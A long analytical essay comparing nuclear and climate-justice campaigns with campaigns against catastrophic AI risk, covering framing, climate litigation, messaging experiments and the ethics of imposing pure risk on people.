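Trippenbach and colleagues argue that memories of Hiroshima and other bombed cities explain the success of *The Day After*. If they are right, nuclear campaigns may be a poor guide to AI. They make the same argument about the treaties of the 1950s and 1960s, and credit that period's movement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The last claim is doubtful, because the agency grew out of a proposal Eisenhower made in 1953.

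The objection is strongest against the humanitarian campaign, which could hardly have existed without survivors. It is weaker against the fallout campaign, because the most persuasive victims there were children in Missouri, whose parents did not need to remember an air raid to worry about fallout in milk.

The timing of protest also counts against memory as the main explanation. Protest driven by memories of the bombing should have been strongest soon after 1945 and faded as that generation died. In the United States, it instead rose in the late 1950s, fell after the 1963 test ban treaty, peaked in the early 1980s and then fell again. Memories of the war can't explain these swings, though they may have made people readier to respond. Atmospheric tests and Reagan's nuclear build-up fit the dates much better.

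After Hiroshima, however, nobody in 1982 could reasonably doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. People could still disagree about whether deterrence would hold or whether a full nuclear war would end civilization. AI campaigners have to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe at all before they can discuss how likely it is. They also have no survivors of an AI catastrophe to speak at their events.

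Campaigners against AI catastrophe also have no equivalent of strontium-90. Atmospheric tests helped develop the weapons people feared and left strontium-90 in children's bodies, where laboratories could measure it. Training a more dangerous AI model leaves no such trace in children living far away. Campaigners can point to other injuries from AI, but they would have to show that these come from the same activity as the extinction risk. Even then, a government might address the injuries and let the dangerous work continue, as governments did when they moved nuclear tests underground.

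The Freeze is the easiest of the three campaigns to copy, since its main strength was a demand that both rivals stop together. But all three campaigns are unusual. *Introduction* (2025), which opens a set of articles on the nuclear disarmament movement, points out that recognized dangers more often produce no mass response.

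## How did the climate movement turn from future generations to climate justice?

In the early 1990s, climate campaigners faced much the same difficulty that campaigners on AI catastrophe face now. Most of the harm lay decades ahead, nearly everyone was helping to cause it, and many of its victims had not been born. By 2015 the movement was talking about "climate justice" and naming the communities that were suffering and the companies it held responsible. The climate had also changed by then, so campaigners could point to victims who had been hard to find in 1992.

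### A duty to grandchildren

In June 1992 more than 150 governments signed the United Nations climate convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Its first principle asks them to protect the climate "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". The convention begins to accuse developed countries, noting that they had produced the largest share of past emissions and saying that they should take the lead. The Rio Declaration, from the same summit, adds that polluters should in principle bear the costs of pollution. But neither text says that anyone has been wronged. The Global Humanitarian Forum's *Key Points on Climate Justice* later took up the rule that polluters should pay.

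The climate movement drew most of its authority from scientists. Svensson and Wahlström (2021) recount in *Climate change or what* that the Climate Action Network, a coalition that environmental groups founded in 1989, based all its political demands on peer-reviewed science so that climate change deniers could not discredit it.

The appeal to future generations could include blame, but it didn't depend on it. The NASA climatologist James Hansen made the moral case in the title of his 2009 book, *Storms of My Grandchildren*. He explained that he didn't want his grandchildren to say that he had understood what was happening but had not made it clear. He was appealing to duty, and the person he might have blamed was himself. But he also accused others. In 2008 he told Congress that the heads of fossil fuel companies who spread doubt about warming should be tried for high crimes against humanity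 and nature.

Of Gamson's three components, this frame most clearly lacked identity, since it was an aggregate frame with no "they". The injustice component was also weak, because a parent who drives to work harms her grandchildren without malice and usually without much choice. The frame offered some agency, but mostly to governments and experts, while everyone else could recycle or fly less. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw argued in 2010 that presenting climate change as an emergency common to all humanity hides conflicts of interest and does not threaten the existing order. He meant this as a criticism, but it may also help explain why so many governments were willing to sign.

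### From a landfill to Bali

The climate movement took its justice frame partly from the environmental justice movement. In 1982 North Carolina began burying soil contaminated with toxic chemicals in Warren County, a poor and mostly black part of the state. Police arrested more than 500 protesters, and the landfill opened despite the protests. Civil rights groups then argued that companies and officials across the United States were putting hazardous sites where black people lived. In 1991 environmental justice activists met in Washington and wrote a set of principles.

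In 2002 an international coalition met in Bali and used those principles as the model for the *Bali Principles of Climate Justice* (CorpWatch, 2002). The coalition wanted to put "a human face" on climate change, and thought the biggest injustice was that the people suffering most had done least to cause it. The preamble names victims, including small island states, indigenous peoples, fisherfolk and the poor, and culprits, mainly industrialized nations and transnational corporations. The coalition demanded compensation for victims, strict liability for fossil fuel companies and an end to new exploration. The rights of "unborn generations" come last, in the twenty-seventh principle.

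This is also a clear case of frame bridging. A refinery can both make its neighbours ill and warm the planet, and the preamble treats climate change as the global result of this local damage. Residents who closed the refinery would therefore help people on a distant island as well as themselves.

The Bali frame also had weaknesses. Its list of victims includes women, young people and the elderly, who together with the poor make up most of humanity, so its "we" is almost as broad as the one it replaced. The principles also demand a phase-out of nuclear power and a moratorium on large hydroelectric dams, both low-carbon sources of electricity. Someone who cared only about emissions would have hesitated over those demands, but the coalition adopted them because the communities it wanted to represent made them.

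### Two movements in Copenhagen

At the 2007 UN climate summit in Bali, several groups, including Friends of the Earth International, formed the Climate Justice Now! coalition. In its founding statement, Climate Justice Now! (2007) attacked "false solutions" such as carbon offsetting, which lets a polluter pay for reductions elsewhere. A more radical network, Climate Justice Action, formed in 2008 to organize direct action.

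Svensson and Wahlström write that the movement had split by the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. One side still argued from scientific urgency and wanted governments to agree on strong targets, while the other put politics before science and distrusted carbon markets. *Articulating climate justice* (Chatterton, Featherstone and Routledge, 2012) describes how activists held an alternative summit in the city and tied climate change to a critique of the global economic crisis.

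The radicals were a minority in Copenhagen, but by the Paris summit of 2015 the media, governments and even the Climate Action Network were using their language of climate justice, in a somewhat less radical form. The Paris Agreement notes that the concept is important "for some". In the decision they adopted alongside it, governments specified that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation, which is what the Bali coalition had demanded. So campaigners can get their opponents to use the language of justice without getting them to meet their demands.

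### Finding the injured and the responsible

Campaigners made the justice frame more convincing by pointing to communities that climate change was already harming. One was Kivalina, a village of about 400 people, mostly Iñupiat, on a narrow island off Alaska. Sea ice used to protect its shore from autumn storms, but the ice now forms later and the sea is eroding the land. In 2008 the village sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies for the cost of moving. The courts dismissed the case, but both the people harmed and the companies they blamed could be identified.

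Most people harmed by warming are harder to identify. The Global Humanitarian Forum claimed that climate change was killing several hundred thousand people a year by worsening problems such as malnutrition and malaria. Even if the figure is right, these are statistical victims, because malaria killed people before the climate warmed and no doctor can tell which of its victims would have lived without the warming.

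Attribution science narrows this gap. Researchers use weather records and climate models to estimate two probabilities. One, *p*₁, is the yearly chance of a disaster at least this severe in the present climate. The other, *p*₀, is the chance in a simulated climate without human emissions. The share of the risk that is due to those emissions is

1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

If a heatwave has a 4 per cent chance of happening each year, and would have had a 1 per cent chance without the emissions, the share of the risk due to the emissions is 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 75 per cent. Over a long period, three out of four such heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions, though nobody can identify which ones.

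Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen applied this method to the European summer of 2003, when heat killed tens of thousands of people. In 2004 they reported, with more than 90 per cent confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Doubling matters because it attributes at least half the risk to human influence, and civil courts often ask whether something more likely than not caused an injury. In 2016 a team under Daniel Mitchell extended the method to deaths, estimating that the heat killed about 735 people in central Paris in the summer of 2003 and that about 506 of them died because of human-caused warming. On those figures, a family who lost someone in Paris could say that warming was probably responsible, which parents in St. Louis could never say about strontium-90.

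Attribution is less reliable for storms and droughts than for heat, and it usually links a disaster to everyone's emissions together, so campaigners still needed specific polluters to blame. Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Oil companies can answer that their customers wanted the fuel and burned it.

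Evidence of what the companies knew weakens that answer. In 2015 journalists published documents showing that Exxon's scientists had briefed its managers about warming since the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes later compared the company's internal projections with what happened, and judged 63 to 83 per cent of them accurate. Yet for years Exxon publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone, and in 2019 a New York judge found that the state had not proved that the company deceived investors. But a company that sells a harmful product and hides what it knows is much closer to Gamson's selfish wrongdoer than one that just sells what people want.

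Two of these three sources of blame require harm that has already happened. Kivalina could not have sued over a coast that was still safe, and attribution scientists need a disaster to study. Internal documents can show, before anyone has been hurt, that a company knowingly took a risk, so they are the easiest of the three for AI campaigners to use.

### The grandchildren speak

The movement took up the cause of present victims while still appealing to the interests of future generations. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, began missing school to protest outside the Swedish parliament, asking why she should study for a future that nobody was trying to save. In September 2019, about 7.6 million people in 185 countries joined the strikes she inspired, known as Fridays for Future.

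Greta Thunberg addressed the same subject as Hansen, but she belonged to the generation he had worried about as a grandfather. She told the UN climate summit in December 2018 that adults were stealing their children's future. Thunberg will be 47 in 2050, so she didn't need to settle whether anyone can wrong people who do not yet exist. The strikers also had an identifiable opponent, the adults in power. Severn Cullis-Suzuki had spoken in a similar way at the Rio summit in 1992, when she was twelve, telling delegates that she was fighting for her future. She was widely admired, but no mass movement followed, so a young person claiming to be the wronged party is not enough on its own to start one.

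The strikers were angry, however distant the harm was. In *Protest for a future II*, De Moor, Uba and colleagues (2020) surveyed protesters in 19 cities that September and found that most felt worried, frustrated and angry about climate change, though few felt hopeless. Almost a third were 19 or younger. The organizers had explicitly invited adults, which made the divide between generations less clear but probably made the crowds larger.

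Fridays for Future's demands were closer to those of 1989 than to those of Bali. The movement mostly asked politicians to listen to the science and act on it. Thunberg sometimes said that the whole system had to change, but Svensson and Wahlström found no explicit call for system change on the movement's website or in the Facebook events for the strikes they studied.

Thunberg, a Swedish teenager, was also an awkward representative of the people suffering most. In January 2020 the Associated Press cropped the Ugandan activist Vanessa Nakate out of a photograph with Thunberg and three other white campaigners, and the resulting row drew attention to who was speaking for the movement. Its activists came to use the phrase "most affected people and areas", or MAPA. Fridays For Future's *What is MAPA and why should we pay attention to it* explains that a global emergency affects social groups differently.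 According to the CJ-JT Wiki's *Fridays for Future Most Affected People and Areas*, a collective of that name has members from about 60 countries in the Global South, and some black, indigenous and other non-white members from richer countries. The collective combined the generational claim that the school strikers had revived with the older argument from Bali.

### What the marchers wanted

Leaders and founding documents may say little about what ordinary protesters think. Wahlström, Wennerhag and Rootes (2013), in *Framing "The Climate Issue"*, surveyed people at three marches around the 2009 summit, in Copenhagen, Brussels and London, and asked how to solve the climate problem. They found little evidence of a climate justice frame among the rank and file. Rootes and Saunders, in *Studying COPs*, give the figures for Copenhagen, where 538 organizations from 67 countries had called the march:

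| Solution | Share of Copenhagen respondents |
|---|---|
| Legislation or policy change | 43.5% |
| Change in individual behaviour | 35.2% |
| System change | 24.2% |
| Technological improvements | 22.4% |
| Global justice | 17.2% |
| Change in industry or production | 11.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because people could name several solutions. About 44 per cent of respondents identified with the global justice movement, so many of its supporters must have proposed something other than global justice as a solution for the climate. The questionnaire was in English and about seven in ten respondents were Danish or Swedish, so the sample may have missed some of the marchers from poorer countries, who had the most reason to use the frame.

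Surveys at the school strikes a decade later showed a similar pattern. Svensson and Wahlström analysed responses from protesters in seven European cities in March and September 2019. Of the 11,021 surveys handed out, 2,404 were returned, and 2,053 of those had a usable answer on what should be done. Almost half of these 2,053 respondents mainly wanted governments to act within the present system, through measures such as taxes and regulation. The category closest to the radical justice frame was "civic system change", in which ordinary people transform the system from below. Using a statistical model, Svensson and Wahlström estimated that the probability of a protester giving this answer rose from 12 per cent in March to 17 per cent in September. It was 22 per cent for people on the far left and 7 per cent for those in the middle.

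Protesters aged 31 to 70 were more likely than those under 19 to want civic system change, while teenagers were more likely than most adults to recommend lifestyle changes. The justice frame was supposed to replace the idea that everyone is an emitter, but that idea was still popular among teenagers, who had the most reason to call themselves wronged.

These results probably understate how many protesters saw an injustice, because both studies classified the solutions people proposed. Someone can believe that oil companies have wronged the poor and still favour a carbon tax. Rootes and Saunders report that 35 per cent of respondents at a London march in 2015 blamed capitalism or industrialism, a larger share than proposed system change in Copenhagen. Svensson and Wahlström also counted only the main idea in each answer, so comparing their figures with the Copenhagen ones can't show whether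 justice language became more common between 2009 and 2019. Like Ketelaars's data, both surveys leave out people who didn't protest.

### Somebody in particular

Campaigners can speak for humanity, but climate lawyers had to look for particular people to represent. A claimant in court usually has to show that she has suffered an injury, that the defendant helped cause it and that the court can do something about it.

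*Juliana v. United States* began in 2015 with 21 claimants, including Hansen's granddaughter Sophie. Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Appeal in Climate Change Lawsuit* (2025) gives their ages as 8 to 19. The suit also listed "future generations" as a claimant, with Hansen as their guardian. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the young people had suffered concrete injuries. One said floods had repeatedly forced him to leave his home, and another said water shortages had driven her from hers. The court also accepted that the claimants had enough evidence on causation to go to trial. But the claimants wanted a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and two of the three judges thought only the political branches could provide one.

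ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends* reports that the appeals court rejected a revised suit in May 2024 and the Supreme Court refused to revive it in March 2025. The plaintiffs never got a trial, but OPB (2025) credits them with inspiring dozens of similar cases. Some of them have since taken their complaint to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, as *Juliana Youth v. United States of America*.

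In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people in Montana asked a court to strike down a state law that barred regulators from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects such as mines and power plants. A court could easily grant this request, and the claimants were helped by a state constitution that guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". Judge Kathy Seeley ruled for them in 2023 after a trial. *Montana Supreme Court affirms decision in Held, historic youth climate case* (2024) reports that she found the state's emissions were a "substantial factor" in harming the claimants, and that the state's highest court upheld her decision by six votes to one.

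The legislature responded in 2025 with new laws that narrow environmental reviews. *Court won't move climate lawsuit to eastern Montana* (Drew, 2026) reports that the laws also stop the state from setting stricter air pollution standards than the federal government. The Montana Supreme Court declined to strike these laws down directly, so 13 of the original claimants and three others filed a new case in January 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *Held v. State* lists rulings up to August 2026 on where to hear the case and who may join it, but no court has yet decided whether the laws are constitutional.

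The most successful European case was brought by older women rather than young people. TRT World's *Europe's top court condemns Switzerland in landmark climate ruling* describes the claimants as an association of 2,500 women with an average age of 73. They argued that heatwaves particularly endangered older women, which allowed them to present climate change as a current threat to their own health. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change.

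The court let the association sue on behalf of people at risk, but it rejected the claims of four women who had also applied in their own names, because none of them met its very strict test for being a victim. On the same day it rejected two other cases. One was from a former French mayor who no longer lived in the town he feared the sea would flood. The other was from six young Portuguese people and failed mainly because they had not tried their own country's courts first, so the result does not show that judges prefer the old to the young.

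The court let Switzerland choose its own measures, which the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe now supervises. In September 2025 the Committee invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent body to monitor its climate policy. Switzerland refused on 30 September 2026. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) treats the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began with the judgment. *Klima-Urteil* (Anliker, 2026) reports that the women and Greenpeace want the Committee to take a harder line. The Committee can criticize a government and send the case back to the court, but it can't cut Swiss emissions itself.

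## Did the climate justice frame win more support?

Campaigners could use the climate justice frame to recruit people to the movement, win public sympathy, or improve policy, but these aims can conflict. Many environmental justice groups oppose carbon capture, which lets power plants keep burning fossil fuel near people who breathe their other fumes. A campaign that rejects carbon capture keeps those groups as allies but may lose Republicans. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested Americans' support for clean electricity rules, and only the version that allowed carbon capture raised Republican support.

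### Who joined, and who gained influence

Nobody has measured how many people joined the climate movement because of the justice frame. The People's Climate March in New York in September 2014 is probably the best evidence that it helped. Several hundred thousand people took part, with indigenous people and residents of polluted neighbourhoods at the front and trade unions behind them. But the march's slogan, "To change everything, we need everyone", was a clear aggregate frame, so people could have come for either message.

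In Europe, the climate justice frame doesn't seem to have drawn many of the people it is meant to help into protests. Surveys at the 2019 school strikes found that most participants were female and most of the adults had been to university.

It is easier to show that some groups gained influence than that the frame won more support. In November 2020 the Bezos Earth Fund, set up by the founder of Amazon, gave $43 million each to three organizations that fund climate justice work and $100 million each to five large, older environmental organizations. In January 2021 President Biden created a White House council to advise him on environmental justice, but President Trump revoked the order that created it on his first day back in office in 2025. The Solutions Project, one of the three organizations that received $43 million, then consulted experts from inside and outside the movement about its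 message. The aim was to "recalibrate our narrative strategy" after the 2024 election, according to its report *The Narrative Shift* (2026).

### Climate policy with housing attached

The Green New Deal, which American activists and some Democrats took up in late 2018, combined emission cuts with jobs, housing and health care. Bergquist and her colleagues tested that strategy on 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019. In their main experiment, each person saw three pairs of randomly assembled climate packages and chose one from each pair. The researchers calculated how much each element changed a package's chance of being chosen.

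| Element | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Government spending of $500 billion a year, not $100 billion | −9 |
| Household energy bills up $35 a month, not $10 | −12 |
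| Household energy bills up $55 a month, not $10 | −21 |

People had to pick one package from each pair even if they disliked both, so they chose half the packages overall, whatever was in them. These figures therefore don't show that adding housing would lead 11 more Americans in every hundred to support a climate law.

The researchers also varied spending separately from content, so a package with affordable housing was as likely to cost $100 billion as one without it. If the housing raised spending to $500 billion, and the effects simply add together, the package would gain 11 points from the housing and lose 9 from the higher spending. If the housing instead added $25 to the monthly rise in energy bills, the package would lose a point overall.

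The experiment also tested policies rather than frames. Nobody told participants that anyone had been wronged, and a tenant might choose the housing package because her rent is too high. The result may still be useful to a politician who wants the bill to pass, but it provides little evidence about injustice framing. A second experiment came closer to identifying a culprit by including measures against fossil fuel companies. Of these, only ending the companies' subsidies raised support, and Democrats accounted for most of the effect.

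Adding health insurance or free college to a package raised support more among black and Hispanic Americans, two of the groups the justice frame is about, than among white Americans. Both policies also made Republicans less likely to choose a package, while housing and the minimum wage left them indifferent. A package can therefore gain support overall and still widen the gap between the parties.

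### Race, class and who is to blame

*Racial Equality Frames and Public Policy Support* (2021), by the political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla, came closer to testing a frame. They kept each policy the same and varied whether the argument for it was about race, class, or both. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* lists the six policies, which included the Green New Deal, a $15 minimum wage and student debt relief.

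The class argument raised support by 2.1 percentage points, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the blog Jabberwocking. The other two arguments had no detectable effect. Teixeira (2021), in *The Negative Payoff to Racial Framing of Policy Issues*, read this as proof that racial framing reduces support for progressive policies. He is right that racial framing did worse than class framing, but the pooled result doesn't show that it reduced support. Only one of the six policies concerned the climate, and the racial argument was about which race would benefit rather than who did the damage.

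In a study published in 2017, Lorraine Whitmarsh and Adam Corner tested climate narratives on an audience in Britain. People on the left strongly accepted the narrative about social justice, while people on the right reacted against it.

The British result comes from a review of earlier work in *Climate justice beliefs related to climate action and policy support* (Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own survey covered 5,627 adults in 11 countries. Two thirds had never heard of climate justice, yet 78 per cent agreed that poor people suffer more from climate change and 70 per cent agreed that exploitative systems like capitalism drive it. Fewer agreed that it hits indigenous people and people of colour harder (57 per cent) or women harder than men (41 per cent). So more people accepted the Bali principles' claim about who is to blame than some of their claims about who is harmed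 most.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were also more likely to support climate policies and to have taken action. But as Ogunbode and colleagues say, a single survey can't show which came first. Some people may have joined a climate group and then learned about colonialism there. Agreeing with any of the nine statements in the measure also raised the score, so anyone who tends to agree with survey questions would score high. And the analysis of climate action and policy support covers only 3,649 people, apparently because it left out everyone who answered "don't know" to at least one statement, who are the people a campaign would most need to persuade.

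A justice frame may not unite victims and culprits. In one cited experiment, players in an economic game learned how much their predecessors had emitted and then decided how much to pay towards stopping climate change. Successors of high emitters offered more, and successors of low emitters offered less. That seems fair, but a movement needs both groups to contribute.

### Is the older frame any better?

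Appeals to future generations are attractive because concern for those generations had little or nothing to do with political party in earlier studies cited by Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023). But Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) suspect that this concern has little effect on everyday behavior because people seldom think about it. Experimenters have therefore tried reminding people of it.

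Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, recruited 312 Americans online and randomly asked some of them to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Everyone could then promise an environmental charity part of a $10 bonus they might win. The essay writers offered $3.34 on average, compared with $2.31 for the rest. The difference is large, but the comparison group wrote nothing, and spending six minutes describing the good you will do might make you more generous towards any cause. In follow-up experiments, thinking about a legacy seemed to change behaviour only when people felt some control over the outcome, a feeling close to what Gamson calls agency.

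Larger studies have found weaker effects. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to future generations was among the best ways to raise support for climate policy, but raised it by less than 3 points on a 100-point scale. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes another study, in which thinking about future generations made women, but not men, more willing to make sacrifices for those generations.

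Reading a letter may do less than writing one. Powdthavee and colleagues gave American parents AI-written letters, which didn't detectably change policy support or donations and made a good future seem less likely. The analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios they were given, which left 659 who saw the factual report, 515 who had a letter from a stranger and 480 who had one from their own future child. If the groups started out about equal, more parents gave up on the letters, and those who continued were probably keener than average, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were. Even so, given the margin of error, the child's letter could have raised the share who donated by as much as 10 percentage points.

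### Health, costs, greed and grandchildren

Most of this research tests one idea at a time, so it can't show whether appeals to justice work better than appeals to health or grandchildren. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) compared the ten most-cited strategies in one experiment with 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. According to an online summary of the megastudy, an appeal to preserving the existing system most increased people's intention to act politically, and 12 of 90 tests found a difference between the parties. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences. With so few differences overall, the parties responded in much the same way, which counts against the idea that every climate message has to suit one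 side or the other.

A much bigger comparison comes from the Potential Energy Coalition, an American group that designs climate campaigns. The research covered more than 83,000 adults in six countries, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which helped fund it. Messages about pollution, health, affordability, energy security and future generations raised support by more than 10 points. BriefGlance's *The Climate Code* reports that an appeal to protect what you love for future generations did best in Canada, while messages about health risks and protecting nature did best in Britain. In Italy, a message about corporate greed raised support for cutting fossil fuel pollution by 20 points among people on the right.

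These effects are several times larger than those Voelkel and colleagues found, and they come from an organization promoting its own guide to messaging. The Italian figure is also the highest for any right-leaning group in the study. When researchers test many messages on many groups, the largest result is usually partly luck, so it tends to shrink when someone repeats the test.

Potential Energy Coalition's *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) advises campaigners to stop moralizing and to talk about costs that people already feel, such as insurance premiums and energy bills. This advice is compatible with injustice framing. The moralizing it objects to is about what people should and shouldn't do, which makes the listener the culprit, while the message about corporate greed blames somebody else. An injustice frame can also present a household angry about its insurance premium as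 the victim, without mentioning colonialism.

All of this concerns attitudes more than joining. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) comes closer, because it tested ways to get people to advocate publicly, politically and financially for the climate. It tried 17 exercises on 31,324 people in the United States, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The reported finding that positive messaging drives collective action challenges the view that movements need anger, though positive messages may work by making people believe they can win. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would help most here, which would compare a message that names victims and culprits with messages about health, cost and grandchildren, and count how many people turn up to a meeting after each.

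### What governments adopted

The frame's most visible international success is a fund for "loss and damage", meaning climate harm that a country can't prevent or adapt to. Governments agreed to create it at the 2022 UN climate summit in Egypt and launched it in Dubai a year later. By late 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion, while estimates of the need reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Under the Dubai decision, the fund does not involve liability or compensation. The United States left the fund's board in March 2025.

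It is hard to credit the justice frame with even this much. In 1991, 11 years before activists wrote the Bali principles, Vanuatu proposed an international pool to compensate small islands for sea-level rise, on behalf of an alliance of island states. The frame may have made it more embarrassing for rich governments to keep refusing, but thirty years of storms also had that effect.

A campaign by Pacific law students more plausibly made a difference. In 2019 the students began asking their governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice, and Vanuatu led the effort at the UN. In July 2025 the court advised that a state which breaches its climate obligations may owe full reparation to those it injures. The opinion isn't binding, but it brings liability back into the discussion after governments had carefully removed it.

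In the United States, Biden set a goal in 2021 that 40 per cent of the benefits of certain federal investments, including those in climate and clean energy, should go to disadvantaged communities. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added $3 billion in grants for environmental and climate justice. It passed the Senate with no Republican votes and needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Some justice groups also opposed it because it required new sales of oil and gas leases.

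Trump dropped the 40 per cent goal in January 2025, and that July Congress repealed the grant programme and took back the money the government had not yet committed. The same law cut short the tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars, which had nothing to do with justice and had brought a good deal of investment to Republican districts. It largely kept the credits for nuclear power and carbon capture. This looks more like a preference for certain technologies than a reaction against the justice frame, though it suggests that the justice groups had allies in only one party.

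New York may be a better example of what an alliance can achieve. A coalition that included unions and environmental justice groups campaigned for years for the state's 2019 climate law, which requires that disadvantaged communities receive at least 35 per cent of the benefits of state clean energy spending. Democrats controlled the whole state government by 2019, so the coalition didn't need to persuade Republicans.

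### Did the frame polarize the issue?

Critics of the justice frame, such as Teixeira, think it tied progressive causes, including climate policy, too closely to the left. Its defenders reply that industry and party leaders had already divided the public years earlier, and the timing mostly supports this.

In 1997 roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans. At the time, only a few international networks used the language of climate justice, and hardly any American voter could have heard of it.

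Fossil fuel companies and other businesses began lobbying against emission limits through the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to make ordinary citizens aware of the "uncertainties" in climate science. In 2009 only eight Republicans in the House of Representatives voted for a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Climate justice activists had already condemned this kind of market scheme in Bali.

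Industry may be only partly to blame. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and argued that Republican voters were reacting largely to hearing about climate change from prominent Democrats. If they are right, the older frame polarized people too, because of who was using it.

The critics have a stronger case after 2018. In December of that year, 64 per cent of Republican voters supported the Green New Deal when a survey described it without saying which party it came from. By April 2019, the figure was 44 per cent. Abel Gustafson and his colleagues, who reported these results, found that Republicans who had heard more about the plan liked it less, especially if they watched Fox News. The survey's description hadn't changed, so the plan's contents alone can't explain the drop. But the plan included guaranteed jobs and health care, which gave hostile broadcasters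 a lot to attack, and a narrower plan might have given them less.

It isn't clear that the climate justice frame drove Republicans away from the issue. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58 to 78 per cent in the decade to 2022. Among Republicans it stayed at about 23 per cent, so the gap grew because Democrats became more worried. The justice frame may have contributed to that, or it may have stopped Republicans from becoming more worried too, but we can't tell which from these figures.

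We don't know whether the climate justice frame won more support, because no otherwise similar movement kept its focus on future generations. The closest comparison is Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American group that has courted both parties since 2007 and wants a carbon tax with the money returned to households. Only one Republican co-sponsored the House bill it backed in 2019, so avoiding the justice frame did not win over Republican politicians. But climate was already a Democratic issue by then, and other campaigners' talk of justice may have made the group's task harder. Worse heatwaves, cheaper solar panels, Donald Trump and Greta Thunberg may also have affected support over the decade. Claims that the justice frame built the modern climate movement, or that it ruined the chance of a broader one, are therefore guesses.

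## Who is wronged by a catastrophe that has not happened?

Climate campaigners eventually found specific people to speak for, such as the residents of a village losing its shore and older women at risk from heat. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk can speak for everyone alive, today's children, people not yet born, or people affected by the AI incidents of 2026. The claim on behalf of everyone alive is the boldest, because it implies that they have already been wronged.

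### Nobody asked

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that could far outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Institute counts more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon also signed.

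The demand for buy-in is a demand for permission, which developers could lack even if every scientist were satisfied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, making the underlying complaint: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

A campaign website called *Do not accept* presents the same complaint as a parody of the terms people agree to when they sign up for an app. One term reads "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", and below it is "You don't have to accept this". Nearly everyone has clicked "accept" on something they never read, so the parody presents an unfamiliar danger in a form people recognize. It may also remind them that they usually gain little by refusing.

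If exposing people to a risk without their consent wrongs them even when it never harms them, campaigners can claim an injustice before anyone dies. The victims would be alive and able to complain, and the wrong would have occurred when a company decided to go ahead with the risky activity.

### Russian roulette on a sleeping man

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, a term Smith takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks". Almost everyone would say that the gunman did something wrong. A bystander could have used force to stop him, the state could punish him, and his enjoyment of the act wouldn't justify it.

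It is hard to say what someone loses when they are exposed to a risk but never injured. Claire Finkelstein argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that the risk is itself a harm. Rowe (2021) sets out her argument in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* On her account, people have "a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks" and would rather not face a chance of injury, so imposing a risk on them damages that interest and leaves them worse off.

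Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argued instead that the loss is one of autonomy. People run their own lives by choosing among options, and a risk can make some of those options unsafe. A trap on a path does this even to someone who happens to walk another way. Oberdiek accepts that some risks are too remote to count, such as the risk from a trap deep in a forest to someone who lives and works in a city.

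Oberdiek's argument fits drunk driving better than it fits extinction. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any moment, but none of the patient's choices makes that more likely. The surgeon has not made any one option more dangerous than the rest, yet has obviously done the patient a serious wrong. The risk of extinction by AI is similar for most people, who can't avoid it by moving house or changing jobs.

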